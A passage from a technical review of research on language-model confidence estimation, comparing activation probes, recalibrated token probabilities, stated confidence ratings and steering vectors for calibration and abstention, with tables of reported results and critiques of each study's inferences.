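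On trivia, the simpler of these outside classifiers did slightly better than the activations, so a high AUROC on familiar questions is possible without self-knowledge. The same comparison would be a useful control for the 0.80 correlation. The activations did better on new kinds of factual question. Their AUROC was 5 to 18 points above the best alternative for naming a city's country and 10 to 22 points above it for birth years. It was also much better on simple sums. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, every method did poorly, and more trivia data didn't help. The signal was strongest and most consistent in the largest model.

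Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, are more pessimistic. They trained over 2,000 probes and scored each by discarding the least confident answers first and tracking the quality of the rest. A score of 1 matches a perfect ordering, 0 matches a random one, and a negative score is worse than random. For a simple probe on middle-layer activations, averaged over three sets of short-answer questions, the scores were:

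| What the probe was trained on | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| A mixture of other datasets, including similar tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Several datasets from different tasks | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| No probe, only the probability of the answer | 0.57 | 0.64 |

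The probe never performed as well as the answer's plain probability on datasets other than the one it was trained on. Of the eleven methods tested on short answers, only one beat that baseline on unfamiliar data. It did so in one setting for one model, and it uses the answer's probability as an input. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with stated confidence and with the outside classifiers, but not with token probabilities, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Variety in the training data also seems to matter more than similarity to the test data, since training on several unrelated datasets worked better than training on a single related one for both models.

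For long answers, such as summaries, the answer's probability did not help predict correctness (−0.01 for Llama). The probe scored 0.32 on data similar to its training data and between 0.03 and 0.12 on other data. Stacey and colleagues found that the probe transferred better when a language model graded the training answers instead of an automatic measure of factual consistency.

When they fitted a new linear probe to each dataset, it worked well again. The information is still in the activations, but it lies in a different direction. An operator who moves to a new task will therefore probably need to grade some answers and refit the probe. A small number of answers may be enough, since Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results on trivia from as few as 160 examples.

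### The ACUTE protocol

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such estimators. ACUTE trains a random forest, in this case 500 decision trees that vote, to predict whether an answer is right. Its versions differ in the forest's inputs. One uses the activations of a single layer, averaged over the answer's tokens. Another uses the similarity between each layer's activations and the last layer's. A third compresses every layer's activations to 10 or 20 numbers and combines them. All the versions also include the answer's probability, which added almost nothing.

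To score the estimators, the team devised a measure called EURO, which asks how well a user would do by accepting answers above a confidence threshold and rejecting the rest:

EURO(u) = [(1 − u) × right answers accepted + u × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − u) × all right answers + u × all wrong answers]

The number u, between 0 and 1, is both the threshold and the weight on avoiding errors. In the earlier example, at u = 0.6, the matched model scores 0.72 because the user accepts the easy half and rejects the hard half. The flat model scores 0.61 because the user accepts everything. Averaging over all values of u gives a single score, but even a constant forecast scores as high as 0.75 when half the answers are right.

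Averaged over six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, the results were:

| Estimator | MMLU | APIGen (calls to software tools) | SciTLDR (summaries of papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Answer probability, recalibrated | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Best ACUTE version | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Recalibration alone lowered calibration error as far as ACUTE did, and further for tool calls (0.02 against 0.06). But a constant forecast scores 0.777 on tool calls, so the recalibrated probabilities were hardly more useful than knowing the overall accuracy. The activations helped separate correct from incorrect outputs, which recalibration cannot do. Most versions of ACUTE did better with 25 graded tool calls than the recalibrated probabilities did with 1,000. When the researchers replaced the activations with random noise, the score fell back to 0.778, so the gain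 came from the activations and not from the forest. On summaries, the activations produced almost no gain.

These results come from held-out examples of the same three benchmarks. Subramani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a 30-billion-parameter model and found the same pattern for tool calls, with a score of 0.87 against 0.82 for the best recalibration. This shows that the method works on another model, but not that a forest trained on tool calls would work on medical questions. Given what happened to Stacey and colleagues' probes, one should test such transfer before relying on it.

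### Ambiguous questions and the behaviour test

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, but it can also come from an ambiguous question. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which even a model that knows every result can't settle until the user names the sport. A model should search when it lacks knowledge and ask the user to clarify when the question is ambiguous, so a single number that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty is a poor guide to which it should do.

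Ambiguity in a question can make uncertainty signals overstate or understate the chance of error. If a model spreads its probability over several answers, each correct under some reading, it looks likely to be wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives this as one reason uncertainty scores predict errors less reliably on ambiguous questions. A model may also settle on one reading and answer it every time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that token probabilities and repeated answers then both indicate certainty, even though the model has only guessed what the user meant. As a remedy, *From Answers to Interpretations* proposes measuring the spread of plausible readings without generating any answers.

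Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, paired ambiguous sentences with rewrites that removed the ambiguity. They averaged the difference in activations to get a direction for each of four types of ambiguity, such as words with two meanings and sentences with two possible structures. They then asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured how steering along these directions changed its preference for "Yes" over "No". Steering had a larger effect on the ambiguous sentences, mainly in the lower-middle layers, though the effect was weak. A direction that only encouraged "Yes" would have affected every sentence equally.

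Steering can also make a model's judgement worse, as one of their examples shows. Asked when "the current Dalai Lama" was born, the model said there was no ambiguity. When steered toward ambiguity, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, although the word "current" settles which one is meant.

Steering improved confidence estimates only sporadically. Nikas and colleagues had more success with DART, a form of fine-tuning that penalises changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions, most heavily on questions the model already answers well. They measured confidence mainly by the probability of the answer. On AmbigQA, a set of open questions that often have several readings, ordinary fine-tuning cut the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.543 to 0.127, and DART cut it to 0.090. DART with random directions reached 0.136, so the ambiguity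 directions contributed something. But the average EURO scores of the three were almost identical (0.777, 0.778 and 0.774), so users deciding which answers to accept would hardly have noticed the difference. Nikas and colleagues caution that DART's success doesn't prove they found representations of ambiguity, and they did not compare ambiguity with difficulty or general uncertainty.

The behaviour test also provides little evidence on correctness. Models that sometimes answer "I don't know" do so more often when the trivia probe's score is low, but this is only a correlation. Kumaran steered Gemma 4 along a direction built from answers with high and low token probabilities. This changed how often the model declined to answer, even after Kumaran removed the part of the direction shared with the one for stated confidence. Some signal related to the evidence for an answer therefore affects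 behaviour. But this is not the direction the correctness probe uses, and Miao and Ungar likewise steered along the direction for stated confidence, not the one that predicts success.

### How much there is to put into words

If an intervention makes stated confidence depend only on an internal signal, the resolution of that confidence can't exceed the signal's. Its best possible Brier score is therefore the outcome variance minus the signal's resolution.

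If a model is right 60% of the time, a constant forecast of 60% has a Brier score of 0.24. With a signal that has an AUROC of 0.66 and the same normal spread as before, a perfect readout would lower that score only to about 0.22. With an AUROC of 0.91, the score would fall to about 0.12. The stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, but with the weaker signal it would rarely help the user decide which answers to check. Improving on a perfect readout takes new information from a search, a second model or further training on the subject, which better wording of the confidence can't supply.

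## Whether stated confidence reports likely correctness

A model's stated confidence often predicts correctness less well than its best internal signal does. Miao and Ungar attribute this gap to poor readout. They argue that the model's activations contain a good estimate of its chance of success, but most of that information is lost when the model states its confidence. Kumaran argues instead that stated confidence mainly reflects how committed the model is to its answer. Connecting the rating to the correctness signal should fix a poor readout. But if the rating reflects commitment, raising or lowering it may also change which answers the model gives, without making the rating or the decision to answer more accurate.

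### Two nearly perpendicular directions

Miao and Ungar's probe for success rates used a prompt that asked the model only for a solution. They fitted a second probe to predict the same model's stated confidence when the prompt told it to rate its chances without solving the problem. This second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

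Two unrelated directions would give much the same cosine. Qwen2.5-7B represents each token with 3,584 numbers, and in a space that large, the cosine between two random directions is within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. The result therefore shows that the two probes use different directions, but not that their readings are unrelated. Readings along perpendicular directions can still rise and fall together if the activations vary that way, just as taller people tend to be heavier even though height and weight are plotted on perpendicular axes.

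Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for success with ten for stated confidence, to look for links that a single pair would miss. The best-matched combinations of readings had correlations between 0.23 and 0.36 at most layers, and never above 0.40. When they deleted all ten success directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. This suggests that stated confidence depends little on the success signal, and is better evidence for that than the cosine. But the ten success directions explained at most about a third of the variation in success rates, less than the best single probe did, so the check may have missed part of the signal.

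The directions for confidence and success were related differently when one prompt asked the model both to rate its confidence and to solve the question. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar used a different kind of direction, the average activations for high values minus the average for low values. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions partly agreed, with a cosine of +0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt asked for both, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15, so the activations for highly rated questions resembled those for questions the model got wrong.

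Part of the difference between 0.04 and +0.26 probably comes from the method. A difference of averages shows how activations vary with a quantity, while a probe's weights show how best to predict it, and the two can point in different directions. The method was the same for both prompts, so it can't explain the fall from +0.26 to −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this fall "reasoning contamination" and suggest that signs of effort inflate the rating. But their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written either. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem might have.

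Other results are consistent with stated confidence being a poor readout of the model's internal uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated ratings to a compact circuit and reports that intervening on it substantially improves calibration. Neither result establishes what the rating measures, because a rating that reflected the model's commitment to its answer would also do worse than a probe trained on correctness.

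### Where the rating forms

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break after its answer, which changed the confidence rating it gave later. The request for a rating comes after the line break, and a token's computation can draw only on earlier tokens, so the request could not have affected the computation there. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer automatically and store the result, rather than work out its confidence only when asked.

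Steering shows that a position can influence the rating, but not that the model normally relies on it. To test that, the researchers replaced the line-break activations with an average over 100 other answers. This partly disrupted the ratings, so the position does normally contribute. They also transplanted activations from low-rated answers into high-rated ones, which lowered the rating. As a control, they transplanted activations between answers with similar ratings. This caused some general disruption but no comparable shift, so the position carries an evaluation of the answer and not just its content.

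Finally, they traced the information's route to the rating by blocking attention, which lets a token draw on earlier ones. Their short prompt asked for a digit from 0 to 9 after a colon. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer had its effect earlier, at layers 22 to 28. Information thus passes from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating. With a longer prompt the second step didn't show up, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

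Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the line-break activations explained 38%. The rating therefore doesn't just reflect how probable the words were. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the rest as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. They located that evaluation in their experiments, but it could concern whether the answer is true or whether the model is willing to use it.

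### Giving the answer or withholding it

Kumaran's later study of commitment adapts a method from animal research, in which a rat makes a choice and then either waits for a possible reward or gives up. In the first stage, a model answers a question and, in a separate request, rates the answer on ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Some runs asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. The model isn't told about the second stage during the first. The same rating can then be used to predict both whether the answer is correct and whether the model later withholds it.

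Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Over 46 combinations of model, benchmark, abstention prompt and rating format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for abstention than for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero. The difference for stated confidence was about as large in four reasoning models, which write out their thinking first, as in four models that answer directly.

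This difference alone can't refute the view that stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer it rated below 60%, the rating would predict abstention perfectly, however roughly it tracked the truth. Kumaran therefore tried to remove the evidence for the answer from the rating. For each model that answers directly, Kumaran fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from token probability, then kept only the part of the rating that the line didn't explain. The AUROCs on the ten-level scale were:

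| Model and benchmark | Correctness, full rating | Abstention, full rating | Correctness, remainder | Abstention, remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
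| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

When Kumaran removed token probability from stated confidence, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (median 0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token probability, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of the truth.

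### What removing the evidence can establish

Kumaran's argument that the remainder would predict neither abstention nor correctness if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. If the rating is instead evidence plus an equal amount of random error, both normally distributed, and the model withholds the half of its answers with the lowest ratings, the same error also moves answers above or below the threshold. The error that remains after removing the evidence perfectly then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83, but predicts correctness only at chance (0.5). A model whose misjudgement of an answer affects both its rating and its later decision would therefore produce the pattern in the table without any separate readiness to commit.

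The test does rule out the simpler possibility that the rating's errors arise only when the model puts its confidence into words. The rating and the decision come from separate requests, so anything they share beyond the evidence must come from something that recurs when the model processes the same question and answer.

The result also depends on token probability being a good stand-in for evidence. It was the best available predictor of correctness on these multiple-choice questions, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80, though 0.62 is weak. If stated confidence had captured much of the evidence that token probability missed, the part of stated confidence that token probability doesn't explain should have predicted correctness. It mostly didn't, which is reassuring. Similarly, in a separate regression, typically only about 2% of the explained variation in correctness was unique to the verbal ratings.

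Kumaran seems to give too much weight to remainders with AUROCs below 0.5, reading them as a reversal that rules out extra evidence in the rating. When many ratings are identical, subtracting a multiple of token probability ranks those answers in reverse order of token probability. In an extreme case from the same data, nearly all of Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, and the remainder had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80, so reversing its ranking would give 0.20. The ten-level ratings vary more, but the same effect may have lowered their AUROCs, so some of the true values could be at or slightly above chance.

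Token probability is a much weaker stand-in in reasoning models, because after a long chain of reasoning it is often close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven conditions where Kumaran could compare them. Removing token probability in reasoning models leaves much of the evidence in place, so the medians of 0.64 and 0.49, which come only from models that answer directly, may not hold for them.

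### Steering the decision in Gemma 4

In Gemma 4, the probe directions for correctness and later abstention were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. This result is compatible with both accounts, so it can't distinguish between them. Before any mention of withholding, answers already formed two clusters along the abstention direction. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withheld. But Kumaran had fitted the probe to separate withheld answers from the rest, so some of the clustering may come from the fitting.

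Kumaran then intervened. For each layer, Kumaran averaged the activations just after the answer for the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated answers, and took the difference as a direction for stated confidence. The same procedure gave a direction for token probability. In layers 31 to 40 the two had cosines of 0.35 to 0.48, so they overlapped. To keep only what was specific to the rating, Kumaran subtracted the overlap:

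v_specific = v_confidence − (v_confidence · u) u

Here u is the token-probability direction scaled to length 1, and the result is perpendicular to u. Kumaran scaled this resulting vector to 12% of the size of the activations at the last token of the second-stage prompt, where the model makes its decision, and added it there.

Steering toward low confidence made Gemma 4 withhold more answers on 200 questions not used to build the vector. Steering toward high confidence made it withhold fewer, but the effect was smaller, probably because it withheld few answers without steering. Kumaran didn't repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were so similar (a cosine of about 0.80) that little was specific to either.

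In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had earlier steered abstention in Gemma 3, but their experiment showed less about stated confidence. They built their direction by comparing how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of abstaining, in a prompt that already offered abstention, so the direction could have contained the tendency to abstain itself. The direction in the Gemma 4 test came from ratings the model gave before it had the option to abstain.

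The Gemma 4 result is good evidence that stated confidence and the decision to answer or withhold share some internal state, though Kumaran doesn't claim that the rating itself causes the decision. The experiment also can't distinguish the model's readiness to commit from its belief in the answer, because lowering either one should make it withhold more. And a vector perpendicular to the token-probability direction can still carry evidence, just as a person's weight carries information about their height.

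### How both accounts could be partly true

On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's ratings had an AUROC of 0.53 for correctness, while its token probabilities reached 0.66. If scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, the ratings separated the two groups by about a fifth as much as the token probabilities did. So the rating leaves out evidence that the model has, as the poor-readout account holds. Much of what the rating does contain is correlated with the later decision. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence carries some information about correctness.

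How well stated confidence predicts correctness depends on the task. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 answer 7,227 trivia questions in its own words. Its stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.76 for token probability. For the same model, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.56 on SimpleQA, where it chose from four options.

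The researchers then showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. It confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Adding stated confidence to token probability raised the AUROC for predicting this verdict from 0.668 to 0.832. Among wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.737, while token probability did no better than chance (0.481). The researchers asked only about correctness, not about committing to an answer, so the rating may predict later behaviour because both reflect the model's own judgement that the answer is right, which is often mistaken. Stated confidence would then report an estimate of correctness, though a poor one that also guides what the model does next.

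The model's activations contained somewhat more information about correctness than that judgement did. When the model changed a wrong answer, a probe at the line break predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the best combination of ratings and probabilities did no better than chance. This supports the poor-readout account, but the signal is weak.

The two accounts also use different kinds of rating. In Miao and Ungar's central comparison, the model forecasts its success before attempting a problem, while Kumaran asks it to assess an existing answer. The model can miss signs of difficulty in the question when it forecasts, or overrate the answer when it assesses. Each account may be right about the kind of rating it uses.

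A model's stated confidence also depends on the format of the rating. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They asked the models for a confidence number from 0 to 100, one of five confidence labels, and a decision to answer or pass. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −2, and a pass 0. The number had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the label and −0.069 with the decision. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

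That fits poorly with the commitment account, although about 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with anything. By contrast, Kumaran found that numeric ratings from the much larger Qwen 3 235B predicted abstention on SimpleQA with an AUROC of 0.88. Ghosh and colleagues also converted the five labels to fixed probabilities and found that these had almost no correlation with an internal probe's predictions (0.086). But they had trained that probe to predict whether repeated answers would agree, not whether they were right, so the result is little evidence for or against the poor-readout account. Claims about what stated confidence reflects therefore have to specify the model and the format.

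Varying the penalty for an error could separate a model's belief in an answer from its readiness to give it. The penalty doesn't change the chance that the answer is right, but a higher penalty should make the model less ready to give it. Kumaran varied the wording only in the second stage, after GPT-4o had given its ratings. Removing a warning to be careful cut the model's abstention on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. Putting the warning before the rating, with the answer held fixed, would show whether stated confidence also responds to the stakes.

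## Uniform steering: changing confidence on every question

Uniform steering can move a model's stated confidence across most of the scale and make the model answer more or less often. It applies the same intervention to right and wrong answers, so the main check is whether the model's confidence still distinguishes between them afterwards.

### Building the vector and choosing its strength

A confidence vector is the average difference in activations between high- and low-confidence runs, so it also includes the effects of anything else that differed between them. Miao and Ungar compared runs on the same question, which cancelled out the question's difficulty but not the effect of the instructions that encouraged caution or confidence. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, after those instructions, so the vector may partly represent an instruction to sound cautious or sure.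 In their study of how ratings form, Kumaran and colleagues ruled out a different confound by checking that none of the answers contained hedging words such as "maybe".

The next step is to choose the vector's length. Miao and Ungar scale it to the average length of the activations at that layer, n̄:

h′ = h + α n̄ v / ‖v‖

With this scaling, α = 0.75 means the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical activation. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, adding it rotates the activation by about 37 degrees. The experiments added the vector at the last prompt token, at every generated token, or at both, and adding it at the generated tokens gave the most stable results.

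Steering strength varies widely between studies. When Kumaran and colleagues steered abstention in Gemma 3, the strongest vector they added was 6% of the activations' length, while an earlier study of refusals, described below, added vectors about twice as long as the activations. A vector that has no effect at one strength may work at another, or may damage the model.

### What the ratings do

Miao and Ungar measured the average confidence that three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters stated at seven strengths. The models only rated their chances and did not solve anything in these runs. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of the results, in percent, were:

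| Model and dataset | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

Miao and Ungar say that confidence changes approximately linearly with steering strength. That is fair for Llama on MATH, but Mistral's confidence jumps by 28 points between the two lowest strengths and doesn't change between 0 and +0.25.

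Accuracy played no part in setting these levels. Suppose Mistral could solve 40% of the problems. It would be 25 points overconfident with no steering, 59 points overconfident at +0.75, and 17 points underconfident at −0.75. Some strength between −0.75 and −0.5 would make its average confidence match its accuracy, but picking that strength would require already knowing the accuracy.

The averages also don't show whether the model still rated its better answers higher. When the average was near the top of the scale, the model could hardly have done so usefully, because most ratings had to be close together. If ratings average 99 and can't exceed 100, at most one in ten can be 90 or lower.

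A vector built only on MATH moved Llama's average confidence on MMLU, which covers many other subjects, from 3.6% to 76.2% across the same range of strengths, and Mistral's from 8.1% to 86.4%. Qwen's moved only from 58.3% to 68.8%. The direction therefore isn't specific to mathematics, at least in two of the models. But confidence levels are hard to predict. Llama's unsteered confidence on MMLU was 18.7% in this experiment and 48.5% in the main one. The vector has no effect at strength zero, so something else in the set-up, perhaps the prompt or the choice of questions, caused the 30-point difference.

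Vectors from the base models also steered the chat versions, though less smoothly. The chat version of Llama stated an average confidence of 87.8% without steering, 85.8% at −0.25, and 39.2% at −0.5, so getting it to state 70% would require a setting between the last two. Miao and Ungar suggest that chat training left the confidence signal in place and that the chat models fail to read it out. However, the transferred vector controls stated confidence, so its effect on the chat models doesn't show that they kept an estimate of whether they will succeed.

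### Answering and declining

The same kind of push can change whether a model answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions related to what Google's Gemma 2 models know, using a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. One direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the first, and the invented "Turquoise Submarine" activated the second.

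They then steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Pushing along the "unknown" direction made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Pushing along the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

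Unlike a vector built from ratings, these directions carry information about what the model can recall. Uniform steering largely wastes this information, because a push twice as long as the activations outweighs the natural difference between famous and invented names. Ferrando and colleagues found that the "unknown" direction suppresses the attention that normally retrieves facts about a name, so steering may reduce what the model can recall as well as make it less likely to answer.

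*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a search through 32,768 dictionary directions in a small model. A single direction accounted for the causal effect on refusal, by making the model produce the word "As" that opened the refusal. The search found no equivalent for wrong answers, where the strongest candidates reflected topic and phrasing. Strengthening or weakening the refusal direction would change how often the model refuses, but would not identify which answers it should have withheld.

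*TRAPSBench* (2026) found that steering caused needless doubt in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text. A probe on the model's activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of up to 0.91 across datasets. But adding the "unanswerable" direction at one layer made the model abstain on the control questions too. Adding a direction to every question can therefore cause indiscriminate abstention, even if a probe can use that direction to tell the questions apart.

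Kumaran and colleagues give the numbers needed to work out what happens to right and wrong answers. They steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions that it could also decline. Without steering it declined 28.2%. Their figures for the two strongest settings, averaged over layers 30 to 40, give these results per 100 questions:

| Steering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward low confidence | 19.8 | 13.7 | 66.5 |
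| Toward high confidence | 49.9 | 43.1 | 7.0 |

The model answered 59.2% of the questions it attempted correctly when steered toward low confidence, and 53.7% when steered toward high confidence. If steering changed only whether the model answered and not which option it preferred, then going from high to low confidence made it withhold 60% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Declining at random would have withheld equal shares of both, so the model was only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold.

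Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, low-confidence steering is the better of the two settings once a wrong answer loses slightly more than one point. Once a wrong answer loses about one and a half points, declining every question would beat both settings. Steering mainly changed how often the model answered, much as changing a threshold would.

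Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule for when to decline. This split is weaker evidence than it looks. The model chooses the most probable option, so it declines when declining is more probable than the best answer. Their measure of shifted confidence is the change in the difference between those same two probabilities, after rescaling, so it was almost certain to explain most of the effect.

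### When steering reaches the answer itself

When Miao and Ungar steered confidence while the model was also solving the problem, accuracy fell, though they give no figures. They found that the confidence and accuracy directions were opposed under this prompt, but that can't fully explain the drop, because lowering confidence should then have raised accuracy. A simpler possibility is that a large push at every generated token disrupts the model's problem-solving as well as its confidence rating.

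Nikas and colleagues saw a similar side effect in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Steering it along their ambiguity directions on AmbigQA reduced calibration error from 0.543 to 0.458, but also reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 0.554 to 0.504 (F1, where 1 is a perfect match). The EURO score for decisions about which answers to accept rose from 0.540 to 0.599, still well below the roughly 0.75 that a constant forecast at the model's accuracy would score.

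A more ambitious use of steering is to fix the errors that a probe detects. Liu (2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. Liu had the model answer each question ten times and selected the wrong answers to questions it got right at least six times. These errors looked the most repairable, because the model could usually reach the right answer. A probe on the activations at the end of the response distinguished them from correct responses with 81.5% accuracy and from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing the more common class would give 66.7% accuracy in the second comparison.

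Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The main version, which chose a vector according to the type of error detected, changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering every question along the direction that separates correct responses from errors of any type lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The steering was strong enough to affect the model's answers, changing between 38% and 56% of them in three conditions Liu examined more closely. The same code also steered refusals successfully.

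Liu attributes this to an overlap between the error signal and the computation that produces answers. About 88% of the direction for these errors was shared with the general difference between right and wrong responses. Removing the direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. More fundamentally, a signal that an answer is probably wrong may not indicate which answer is right, so we shouldn't expect strengthening or reversing it to produce the right answer.

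The interval for the main version includes gains of up to 2.4 points, and a small trained network that adjusted the activations non-linearly produced a gain of 2.8. The result is therefore stronger evidence against fixed vectors than against intervention in general. The signal was more useful for selecting answers than for steering. A probe trained on correctness had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, and keeping only the 60% of answers it scored highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Stated confidence had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635, but asking for it lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points.

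### The best case for a fixed change

*Wired for Overconfidence* avoids damaging the answers by steering only after the model has given them. Zhao and colleagues had 3-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 answer a question and then rate the answer from 0 to 99, and they steered only at the last token before the rating. Accuracy therefore stays fixed, and any change in the Brier score comes from the ratings.

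To find what inflates the model's confidence ratings, the researchers took questions it got confidently wrong and replaced its answers with the right ones. They kept the cases where this made its confidence drop sharply, and traced the drop to a small set of attention heads and other layer components. For each of the top ten components, they computed the average difference between its output with the model's own wrong answer and its output with the right one. They then subtracted α times that average from the component's output while the model rated its confidence on every question.

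A control experiment on Qwen suggests that this contrast does not separate falsehood from truth. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered its preference for high ratings by 8.5 on the researchers' scale. A different wrong answer of the same type lowered it by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase lowered it by 8.7. The components respond to whether the answer is the one the model gave. Zhao and colleagues accept that they are largely insensitive to correctness, so there is little reason to expect the vector to single out errors.

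It nonetheless reduced miscalibration dramatically. For Llama on PopQA, the results were:

| Strength α | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

When steering strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell by two thirds but the Brier score got worse. Outcome variance can't have changed, and calibration error almost certainly fell along with ECE, so the model's ratings must have lost resolution, by roughly 0.02. The stronger steering probably moved the ratings closer to the model's overall accuracy, and so closer to each other. A researcher who chose the strength by ECE would pick 0.6 over 0.5, even though its ratings are less useful for deciding which answers to check.

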